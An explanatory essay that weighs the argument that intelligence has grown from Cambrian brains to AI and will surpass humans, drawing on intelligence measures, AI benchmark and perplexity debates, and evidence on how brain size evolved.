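# The Growth of Machine Intelligence as Evidence That Intelligence Will Go Beyond Humans

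## What the claim says and what it rests on

Animals have had brains for more than half a billion years. In that time the largest brains became many times larger, one lineage of apes acquired language and later writing, and within the past century people built computers and connected them in networks. Some writers treat all of this as a single process, the growth of intelligence on Earth, and infer from its past that it will continue beyond the human level. This is the trajectory argument. Its evidence is mostly historical and ranges from fossil skulls to microchips.

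The clearest statement of the claim is a short, undated essay by Tim Tyler, *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. Tyler thinks the explosion began with the first brains and has never stopped, while other writers place it in the future, around the time machines overtake people. A synopsis of the essay defines intelligence as skill at turning sensory input into motor output to attain goals with limited resources, and an explosion as exponential growth caused by a chain reaction. Tyler traces this growth through bigger brains since the Cambrian period, bigger skulls among our ancestors, and lately the internet and other links between minds and machines, which have made both people and companies more capable. From this Tyler predicts that "the existing accelerating trend will continue" and will bring superintelligent machines.

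### Good's machine and Tyler's revision

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would fall far behind. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sketches an earlier version, in which people build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby. They educate the second machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. In both versions, the explosion starts at a definite point,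 when a certain kind of machine is built.

Tyler objects that this definition fails to "carve nature at the joints", meaning that it draws a line where no real division exists. A self-feeding process needs only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and Tyler says we already have one, "the man-machine symbiosis". Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or make one without elaborate machinery. Software already translates programs into machine code, reorganizes them, finds errors in them and tests them. Tyler calls it a fallacy to argue that the process cannot have begun because human designers are no cleverer than their grandparents were. Networks of people design today's machines with the help of other machines, and the machines and the networks improve even if the people do not.

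The view called the ongoing explosion here holds that self-feeding growth is already under way in the combined system of people and machines, and that there will be no single day on which machines take over. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, Tyler asks when we should start timing the takeoff if Google builds the first machine to "take off", given that the company had already spent 15 years improving itself. Tyler expects people to hand programming over to machines gradually, and to review the machines' code less often as their confidence grows.

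That forecast has held up rather well. Tyler wrote when machines did "not yet make expert computer programmers". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists among recent AI achievements the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. People also remain part of the process. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that they still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

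One can, however, accept Tyler's description of the present and reject the forecast. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, agrees that civilization as a whole has long improved its own problem-solving, but thinks it does so at a roughly linear pace. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes a similar argument by the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips, and the chips make better computers for designing the next ones. Naam therefore considers Intel a self-improving superintelligence, yet its growth has slowed as it has got larger. Tyler, Chollet and Naam all see a feedback loop that is already running, but only Tyler sees it speeding up.

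Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), and part of his answer also applies to Tyler. He argues that civilization counts as self-improving only if that term covers "any positive feedback loop whatsoever". The world is full of such loops, and some run vastly faster than others, so the forecast depends on how fast the loop runs.

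### Doubling times

The usual way to express a rate of growth is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. Three patterns come up throughout the debate:

- Exponential growth has a constant doubling time.
- Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.
- Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling.

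An example from Yudkowsky, quoted by Tyler in *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), shows how much the first two can differ. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. After three years, computers are four times as fast. Now suppose the researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the one after that takes 4.5, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 36 months, so the hyperbolic formula goes to infinity in the same three years.

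Yudkowsky offered this as a deliberately naive extrapolation. Tyler objects that the 18-month figure never described unaided people, since it came from "humans plus culture, machines, computers and networks". People can also use a formula that reaches infinity without expecting real growth to do so, and the philosopher Toby Ord doubts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that anyone in the field expects it. A hyperbola may fit real growth closely for a while and then fail as some limit comes near, just as an exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve.

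A loop can also change its pace abruptly. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its neutron count doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold. The reaction was that slow because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had alone multiplied at the same rate per generation, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A graph of the slow reaction would not have shown that the fast one was possible. Yudkowsky says that this is not an argument by analogy, and uranium is not evidence about minds. But the example shows that knowing a loop is already running is not enough to conclude that it will keep its present pace. Tyler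 makes a good case that the loop is running. The case that its speed will not change suddenly is weaker, and rests mainly on the expectation that people will leave the loop gradually.

### Four premises

Tyler does not set the argument out step by step. Rebuilt, it needs four premises:

1. Intelligence has grown over the history of life, and the growth has sped up.
2. Human networks and AI belong to the same series as brains.
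3. Whatever has driven the growth will go on driving it.
4. Nothing stops the growth at the human level.

These claims depend on one another more than the list suggests. For example, Tyler supports the claim that growth has sped up with two figures from the roboticist Hans Moravec: from the Cambrian onward, the biggest nervous systems took roughly fifteen million years to double in size, while robot controllers need only a year or two to double their processing power. Each figure alone describes steady exponential growth. The acceleration appears only when brains and controllers are treated as a single series. Anyone who denies that computers continue the series that began with brains has two separate curves, and at least on these figures neither is accelerating.

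Defenders of a single series connect its stages in different ways. Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns puts evolution and technology on one curve. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) links the stages through social organization, with AI as the latest stage.

A different difficulty with the premise about what drives the growth is that natural selection enlarged brains, while engineers, investment and earlier computers improve chips. Tyler brings these together by treating the growth of technology as "just another name for evolution". That description covers the whole history but is too broad to predict much, such as whether computers will be faster in ten years. The chain reaction in which machines help to make better machines is far more specific, and it would support a forecast if its returns did not shrink. But it is also recent,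 so half a billion years of brain growth are weak evidence about it. Tyler does point to older loops, such as animals that used their intelligence to choose mates, but does not examine whether they worked in a similar way.

The last premise is the easiest to defend because it requires only that no barrier lies at the human level. There may well be one further up, and Tyler expects physical limits to slow technology eventually. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least once one counts collectives of AI systems, because engineers can copy a program exactly, run it faster and give it more memory. Good argued from cost that once a machine had the latent intelligence of a baby, spending a small percentage more would buy that of the baby Newton, "and better". None of these arguments relies on fossil brains, so a reader could reject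 the whole historical curve and still expect machines to surpass people.

### Three conclusions

Even if all four premises hold, "intelligence will go beyond humans" could mean that machines surpass any individual human, that they surpass humanity as a whole, or that the growth of their intelligence becomes self-reinforcing.

Good's definition requires the machine to beat any individual person at everything intellectual. Tyler doesn't expect this to happen at a single moment, because machines overtake people one field at a time, as they did in chess and in factoring large numbers.

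Surpassing humanity is much harder, since people have always done their most difficult work together. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term artificial superintelligence for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. That group is the size of a research field or a large corporation, still far smaller than all of humanity. The definition fixes the technology at 2010 because better tools let people do more, which keeps raising the human standard. Without a cutoff, the experts could also build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

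This moving standard is especially awkward for Tyler, because if people and machines form one system, there is no separate human side for the machines to overtake. Genewein and colleagues consider a test that would fit Tyler's view better, in which machines have surpassed us when a system does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They prefer the comparison with experts, partly because people would still have to direct such a system toward results that people find worthwhile.

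Runaway growth is a matter of speed, and it can happen without machines becoming smarter than people. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the work of the economy and output doubles within months, although no agent in the model is smarter than a person. Machines might also pass every individual and then improve slowly, because each further step requires far more computing power than the one before. A continuing trend may be enough to carry machines past individuals, but runaway growth in the hyperbolic sense requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. Genewein and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since friction usually slows growth in finite systems long before the formula reaches infinity.

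People in the industry often conflate these conclusions. Axios quotes Elon Musk as saying, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." But AI could be superhuman at many things even if its growth is about to level off.

### Two meanings of "not the pinnacle"

People who make the trajectory argument often add that humans are not the pinnacle of evolution, which can mean that greater intelligence than ours is possible. Yudkowsky takes this view in the MIRI reply, where he describes human beings as occupying "one tiny little dot in the vastness of mind design space". On this view, the cleverest person who ever lived sets no limit on machines, just as the cleverest chimpanzee set none on people. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned about it. It is very uncertain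 whether this carries over to reasoning in general, but if it does, it supports the premise that nothing stops growth at the human level.

The same words can also mean that evolution adapts each species to its own way of life and doesn't rank them, so no species is at the top. Chimpanzees do better than people at some mental tasks, and Vinding concludes that it is misleading to call humans more intelligent without qualification. This reading seriously weakens the trajectory argument. Without a common scale for intelligence, no single quantity has been rising since the Cambrian, and "beyond the human level" has no definite meaning. Modesty about our position in nature therefore supports the forecast only if it comes with some way of ranking minds.

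Several proponents accept part of the objection. Evans and colleagues deny that intelligence is a single quantity that must lie above or below the human scale, but write that the intelligence explosion "is already here". Tyler says that there is not really such a thing as human-level intelligence. Proponents can accept these points and still claim that intelligence is growing if growth means solving a wider range of problems. Yudkowsky argues along these lines against Chollet that people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not because the problems people can solve are far more general. Breadth ranks one mind above another if the first can do everything the second can do and more. But if a chimpanzee beats a person at even one task, someone has to decide how much each task counts before breadth can rank them. The same is true of a person and a computer that multiplies faultlessly but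 cannot tie a shoelace.

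## Whether one measure of intelligence can cover animals, groups and machines

If breadth can rank two minds only after someone has decided how much each task counts, a common scale needs a rule for deciding. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one that applies to any agent, having found no existing test that general. An IQ score compares a person with other people, which is little use for machines that may outperform one another by many orders of magnitude. An animal's result depends on which sense the test uses (rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell), and it is hard to know whether such a test is right. We have some reason to trust a children's test if it predicts school results. Legg and Hutter point out that if the equivalent for animals were the number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

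### Universal intelligence

They informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they treat every situation as an exchange of signals. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well things are going. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and adjust. The definition places no conditions on what goes on inside the agent, so it covers companies and ant colonies as well as people.

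The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning the rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
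- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

If there were only two environments, one needing 10 bits to describe and the other 20, the simpler one would count 1,024 times as much. An agent that scored 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0 in the complex one would rank above an agent that scored 0.8 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the complex one.

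Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argue that intelligence tests already reward this preference. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but "cannot sympathize" with the appeal to Occam's razor. The complaint has some merit. Preferring simple hypotheses may help an agent guess correctly, but using simplicity to decide which successes count needs a further argument. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages adds only a small constant, but a constant of 10 bits changes a weight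 about a thousandfold. In the example above, a language that swapped the two lengths would reverse the ranking.

The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A trivial program that only records which actions have brought rewards would rank above it. But Legg and Hutter, who invented the measure, cannot say where humans would fall on it. The human brain is specialized for the information that human senses deliver, and they wonder whether a person would score far above some learning algorithms.

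Nobody can calculate K exactly, either, because that would mean running every program shorter than the best known description to see whether any of them produces the same result. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is. A practical test has to use a finite sample of environments.

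The formula's weights add up to no more than 1, and so do the rewards, so no agent can score above 1. The top score belongs to AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power that always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Intelligence therefore cannot keep doubling on the one measure designed to cover every possible mind, which is hard to reconcile with talk of an explosion. Anyone who says intelligence grows exponentially must mean some other quantity. The limit is partly an artifact of the scale, however, since a tiny rise near the top might represent an enormous gain in what an agent can do.

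### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Tyler's definition mentioned limited resources, which Legg and Hutter leave out. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) puts them at the center, defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system scores higher the more the new tasks differ from anything it has met, and lower the more prior knowledge and experience it needed. Deep Blue gets little credit on this view because its engineers supplied the chess knowledge. AlphaGo Zero gets more, but it trained by playing nearly five million games against itself, far more than any human plays in a lifetime.

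Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the puzzles were meant to be very simple for people but beyond the language models of the day, until OpenAI's o3 made marked progress on them. Forethought also observes that when a chart plots scores against computing power on a logarithmic axis, it is hard to tell the gains of o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, from those of brute force. The percentage of puzzles a system solves is therefore little guide to its efficiency unless the computing power it used is also reported.

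A machine can be more skilled than people without learning more efficiently, so the trajectory argument becomes two arguments, one about skill and one about efficiency. A language model trained on more text than a thousand people could read may surpass all of them at a task and still learn more slowly than any of them. Tyler's prediction concerns what machines will be able to do, so greater skill would satisfy it, however inefficiently the machines learned. Chollet's measure doesn't extend easily to animals. A squirrel inherits the results of millions of years of natural selection, and nobody knows how to count that inheritance as prior knowledge. Chollet also restricts the tasks to ones that people find meaningful, and doesn't claim to rank every possible mind.

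### What test scores have in common

Psychologists found a way to measure human intelligence without agreeing on a definition. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical procedure called factor analysis can extract a single general factor, known as g, from these correlations. If AI systems showed the same pattern, one number might summarize their abilities too.

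Evidence suggests that language models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, though more than one factor may be involved. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling, explained the scores better than one. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides more recent but indirect evidence from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well their underlying models predicted web pages, computer code and miscellaneous text, and found that those that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others. Prediction ability and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in a broad index of test scores.

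This is less like g than it looks. Newer models usually have more computing power and data behind them, and developers train them on mathematics, code and prose alike, so scores would rise together even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. A correlation among models also compares models only with other models, just as g compares people only with other people. Neither provides a common scale for people and models, let alone animals.

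Ivanov's study uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method places models and benchmarks on one scale, so it can estimate a model's capability from whichever benchmarks the model has taken. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The predicted score is an S-shaped function of α × (C − D). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If ten more points of capability raised the score to 73%, another ten would raise it to 88%.

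Only the difference between C and D enters the formula, so its predictions would not change if we added 100 to every C and D, or if we doubled every C and D and halved every slope. The zero point and unit size are therefore arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On its original scale, Epoch estimated that the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ivanov cites a gain of 16.6 points a year on the published index.

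A model with 150 points is thus not 15% more capable than one with 130, and no score is meaningfully twice another, so doubling times cannot be defined on this scale. Rates of change can still be compared, because the arbitrary unit cancels out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years it covers as over the two before, with the change around April 2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared. This is a legitimate finding of acceleration if the S-shaped function is right. However, it begins with language models, so it cannot show whether they continue a curve that started with brains. The method also gives each model one number by construction, and would do so even if there were three kinds of ability.

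### The many-dimensions objection

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If intelligence had only one dimension, Kelly argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, horses and gorillas by intelligence, but there is no evidence of such a ranking. According to Kelly, squirrels can remember where they put several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, although their minds are weaker than ours in other ways. Computers already surpass us in arithmetic and memory, and Kelly expects future machines to think in ways that are foreign to us but not superior to ours.

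The objection is still current. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) recalls that the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as whatever intelligence tests test, and complains that nobody since has justified the assumption that intelligence is a quantity.

Kelly is right about the animals, but "smarter" can still mean something. A system that matches another on every dimension and beats it on some is ahead however the dimensions are weighted, which economists and engineers call dominance. To be better at a particular job, a system needs to be better only at what that job demands. A chess engine that wins every game is the better chess player, whatever else it cannot do, and we can say so without first defining intelligence.

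Kelly replies that no single machine will ever dominate us. He argues that engineers cannot optimize every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Such trade-offs constrain designs that have the same resources. A laptop made today is faster than one from 1995, holds more and weighs less, because its makers had better components. Similarly, a general system with more resources can outperform a specialist with fewer, and a person is a specialist that runs on only about 20 watts. What counts as one machine is also a matter of choice. A language model that hands arithmetic to a calculator and chess to a chess engine has, for practical purposes, the abilities of all three. Kelly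 counts these as separate entities, but the distinction would probably not matter to someone competing with the combination for work.

The remaining part of Kelly's claim, that machines may never be better than humans at everything, is quite possibly true. But it matters less than he suggests. Squirrels are still better than people at finding acorns, yet they have no control over whether people cut down the forest.

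The objection is a bigger problem for claims about growth. Kelly looked for evidence that the intelligence of AI was growing exponentially, but found exponential growth only in the resources going into it. Ray Kurzweil, asked for such evidence, replied that AI advances by levels, each of which takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Because the supply of both grows exponentially, he argued, the levels arrive at a steady pace. The same history is therefore exponential when measured by computation and linear when measured by levels. Without a natural unit of intelligence, there is no fact about which measure describes the growth of intelligence.

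### The dispute over perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such limits require a way to measure intelligence. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argued that most of what modern AI does relies on one underlying process, training a program to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should compare models by how well they predict.

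Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone predicting a coin toss. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, after the first and longest stage of training.

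OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at around 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models tested on unpublished OpenAI code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

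Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A cap on loss would therefore push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would leave them time to find better ways of training models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress at 16.6 points a year.

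OpenAI's own curve supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Ivanov's study measured the progress that perplexity misses in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and found that capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the frontier did overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

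Companies could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They nevertheless support a cap as one measure among several, with outside auditors to catch such tricks. Pachocki had conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not translate into specific abilities, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

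Perplexity has a more basic defect as a measure of how far AI exceeds people, because people are bad at predicting the next token. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), found that even a small version of GPT-3 outdid their human participants. By this measure, machines overtook us before ChatGPT existed, when they could not reliably add up a column of figures. Perplexity may still help a company compare its new model with its last one, but it does not show when a model has reached human-level intelligence.

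### Comparisons without a common scale

One can still give two agents the same task, with the same time and tools, and see which does better. This works for comparing a person with a machine, or a team with any of its members. It also works for animals if the experimenter can pose the task through rewards, as in Legg and Hutter's framework, although a failure may mean only that the animal did not understand the task. If one agent does at least as well as another on every task in a list, and better on at least one, one can still rank it higher without deciding how much each task should count.

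Such comparisons are enough to make sense of the prediction that machines will outperform people, one field at a time or in nearly every field. They are not enough to support the claim that a single quantity has been rising ever faster since the Cambrian, because contests rank competitors without measuring how far apart they are, and a growth curve requires those distances. The trajectory argument therefore relies on a proxy for intelligence, such as brain size or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Each proxy has a proper unit and a growth rate that anyone can check, but brain mass in grams cannot be converted into task length in hours.

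## The growth of brains, and whether evolution has a direction

Brain size has the longest record of any of these proxies, because skulls fossilize, while behavior rarely leaves a trace. Filling or scanning the inside of a fossil skull produces an endocast, a model of the space the brain occupied. Harry Jerison, of the University of California, Los Angeles, collected endocast measurements for decades. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* begins its history of the explosion with a chart by Robin Hanson that uses figures from one of Jerison's books. Jerison's last study (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025, in *Digitized endocasts and brains*) covers 172 fossil and living specimens from the past 60 million years.

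### Brains relative to bodies

Large animals have large brains, and much of the extra tissue seems to be due simply to their size. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 7.8 kg, more than five times as much as a person's. Dividing brain weight by body weight overcorrects, because small animals then rank highest. According to a Carleton University article, ants' brains can make up nearly 15% of their body mass, and mice have about the same ratio as people.

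Encephalization avoids both problems by comparing an animal's brain with the brain one would expect at its body size. Jerison's encephalization quotient, or EQ, is:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

Jerison fixed the exponent at 2/3 on theoretical grounds. When a body grows without changing shape, its surface area rises as the 2/3 power of its volume, and Jerison thought of the brain as turning the three-dimensional body into a two-dimensional map. The factor 0.12 gives a typical living mammal an EQ of about 1. These figures come from Jerison and colleagues, with the expected brain and the crocodile's EQ worked out from the formula:

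| Animal | Body | Brain | Expected brain | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70 kg | 1,370 g | 204 g | 6.72 |
| Chimpanzee | 40 kg | 307 g | 140 g | 2.19 |
| Monk saki, a small monkey | 1.5 kg | 40 g | 16 g | 2.52 |
| *Arctocyon*, a mammal of 58 million years ago | 16 kg | 7 g | 77 g | 0.09 |
| American crocodile | 134 kg | 16 g | 314 g | 0.05 |

The human brain in this comparison is 4.5 times as heavy as the chimpanzee's, but the human's EQ is only three times as high because the human body is also heavier. The monkey has a higher EQ than the chimpanzee, though few primatologists would call it the more intelligent animal. *Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence* (Rospars, 2013) cites a 2007 study in which Robert Deaner and colleagues found that plain brain size predicts the mental abilities of non-human primates better than EQ does.

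The baseline is also wrong for large animals. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, fitted brain size to body size in 4,679 species, from insects to whales. A fixed exponent gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the data follow a curve that flattens as bodies get bigger. For the sperm whale, the straight line predicts a 12 kg brain and the curve predicts about 7 kg. Its brain actually weighs 7.8 kg, a third less than the line predicts and a tenth more than the curve predicts.

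Counting neurons changes the order again. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2014 that an African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human brain. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as ours. The sperm whale has the heaviest brain of the three, the elephant has more neurons than we do, and we have a higher EQ than both. Whether humans are at the end of a growth curve for brains depends largely on which measure is used.

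### The largest brains since the Cambrian

Moravec calculated his doubling time from the mass of the largest nervous systems. In an essay for Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, he estimated that they weighed a fraction of a microgram in the Cambrian and weigh several kilograms now. Doubling every 15 million years means about 37 doublings in 550 million years, or an increase of roughly 100 billion times, which fits those estimates. Catastrophes interrupted the growth by killing off the largest animals, though Moravec thought it often resumed faster than before.

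*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) also gives milestones in neurons. Wormlike animals had perhaps a few hundred about 570 million years ago, the earliest fish 100,000 about 470 million years ago, and amphibians a few million about 370 million years ago. Dinosaurs had several billion by 220 million years ago, and people have about 100 billion. If "a few" and "several" both mean three, the successive doubling times are about 12, 20, 15 and 44 million years. The last interval includes a long stall that lasted until the dinosaurs died out, and since then the neuron count has doubled about every 13 million years. These numbers are very rough, but they fit exponential growth with a long interruption, and they don't support the claim that the growth of the largest brains has been speeding up since the Cambrian.

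The clearest acceleration is in hominins, which are humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) reports that brain volume rose from about 450 cubic centimeters in *Australopithecus* to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals, roughly a threefold increase in 3 million years. That is a doubling time of about 2 million years, some eight times faster than Moravec's average. However, hominin brains were never the largest on Earth, since whales and elephants have much heavier ones. Moravec's curve for mass tracks the largest brains, so the hominin curve is not a continuation of it.

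Brain size is an imperfect proxy for intelligence in hominins too. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimeters, no larger than that of *Australopithecus*.

### How a record can rise by chance

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that a maximum can rise with nothing pushing it up. He described a drunkard staggering along a sidewalk between a wall and a gutter. Each step is as likely to go toward the wall as away from it, but the drunkard can't pass through the wall, so he always ends up in the gutter. Life similarly began close to the least complexity that a living thing can have. Some lineages drifted away from that limit, while bacteria stayed near it and remained by far the most common form of life. Brain size also has a lower limit,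 which is having no brain.

Moravec nearly agrees. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* says that new designs "are as likely to increase simplicity as complexity", and that the upper limit of complexity is what grows. It adds that one reason the limit rises is that competitors crowd the simple end of the range, while the complex end is unexplored.

A simple calculation seems to count against Gould. Suppose that the size of a lineage's brain either doubles or halves at each step, with equal probability, but cannot fall below a certain floor. On average, it will be about 8 doublings above the floor after 100 steps and about 16 after 400. Four times as many steps produce only twice as many doublings, so growth by chance alone slows down, whereas Moravec's doublings occur at a fairly steady rate.

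But that calculation follows a single lineage. If the number of lineages grows exponentially, more and more of them have a chance to set a record, so the size of the largest brain doubles at a steady rate even if no lineage tends to evolve a bigger one. Mussini (2023) argues in *Children of time* that animal life did diversify exponentially, and that this widened the range of minds over time. If that is right, chance alone could produce roughly the kind of exponential record Moravec describes, and we cannot tell from the shape of the curve whether evolution favored bigger brains.

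### Testing for a push

The biologist Daniel McShea worked out ways to tell the two cases apart. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, explains that McShea calls a trend passive if the forces acting on different lineages point in different directions, and driven if they point mostly the same way. There are three main tests:

- **The minimum.** A push that acts on every lineage should raise the bottom of the range as well as the top. Random spreading leaves the bottom near the wall.
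- **Ancestors and descendants.** If the trend is driven, most descendants should exceed their ancestors. The ancestor must already be some way from the wall, because the descendants of a very simple animal can hardly avoid being more complex than it was.
- **Subgroups.** A group that starts far from the wall has room to move both ways. If it still drifts upward, something is pushing it.

The answer can differ with scale. *Evolutionary Trends* points out that a trend may be passive across a large group even though each of its branches is driven, if some are driven up and others down. In *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (2001), Steve Wang developed a way to divide a single trend into passive and driven portions.

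Across all animals, brains fail the first test, because sponges have no neurons and jellyfish have no brains, yet both still flourish. For mammals the evidence is mixed. Jerison and colleagues found a few extinct species, including *Arctocyon*, whose relative brain size was below the range of living mammals. They suggested that mammals started at that level and that their lower limit later rose to where it is today. They also found that the neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, grew from about 20% of the brain's surface 60 million years ago to about 50% today. But they used Jerison's traditional methods, which ignore how closely the species are related, and they warn that the results need reanalysis. They also note that relative brain size in mammals fell for a while after the dinosaurs disappeared, because bodies grew before brains did.

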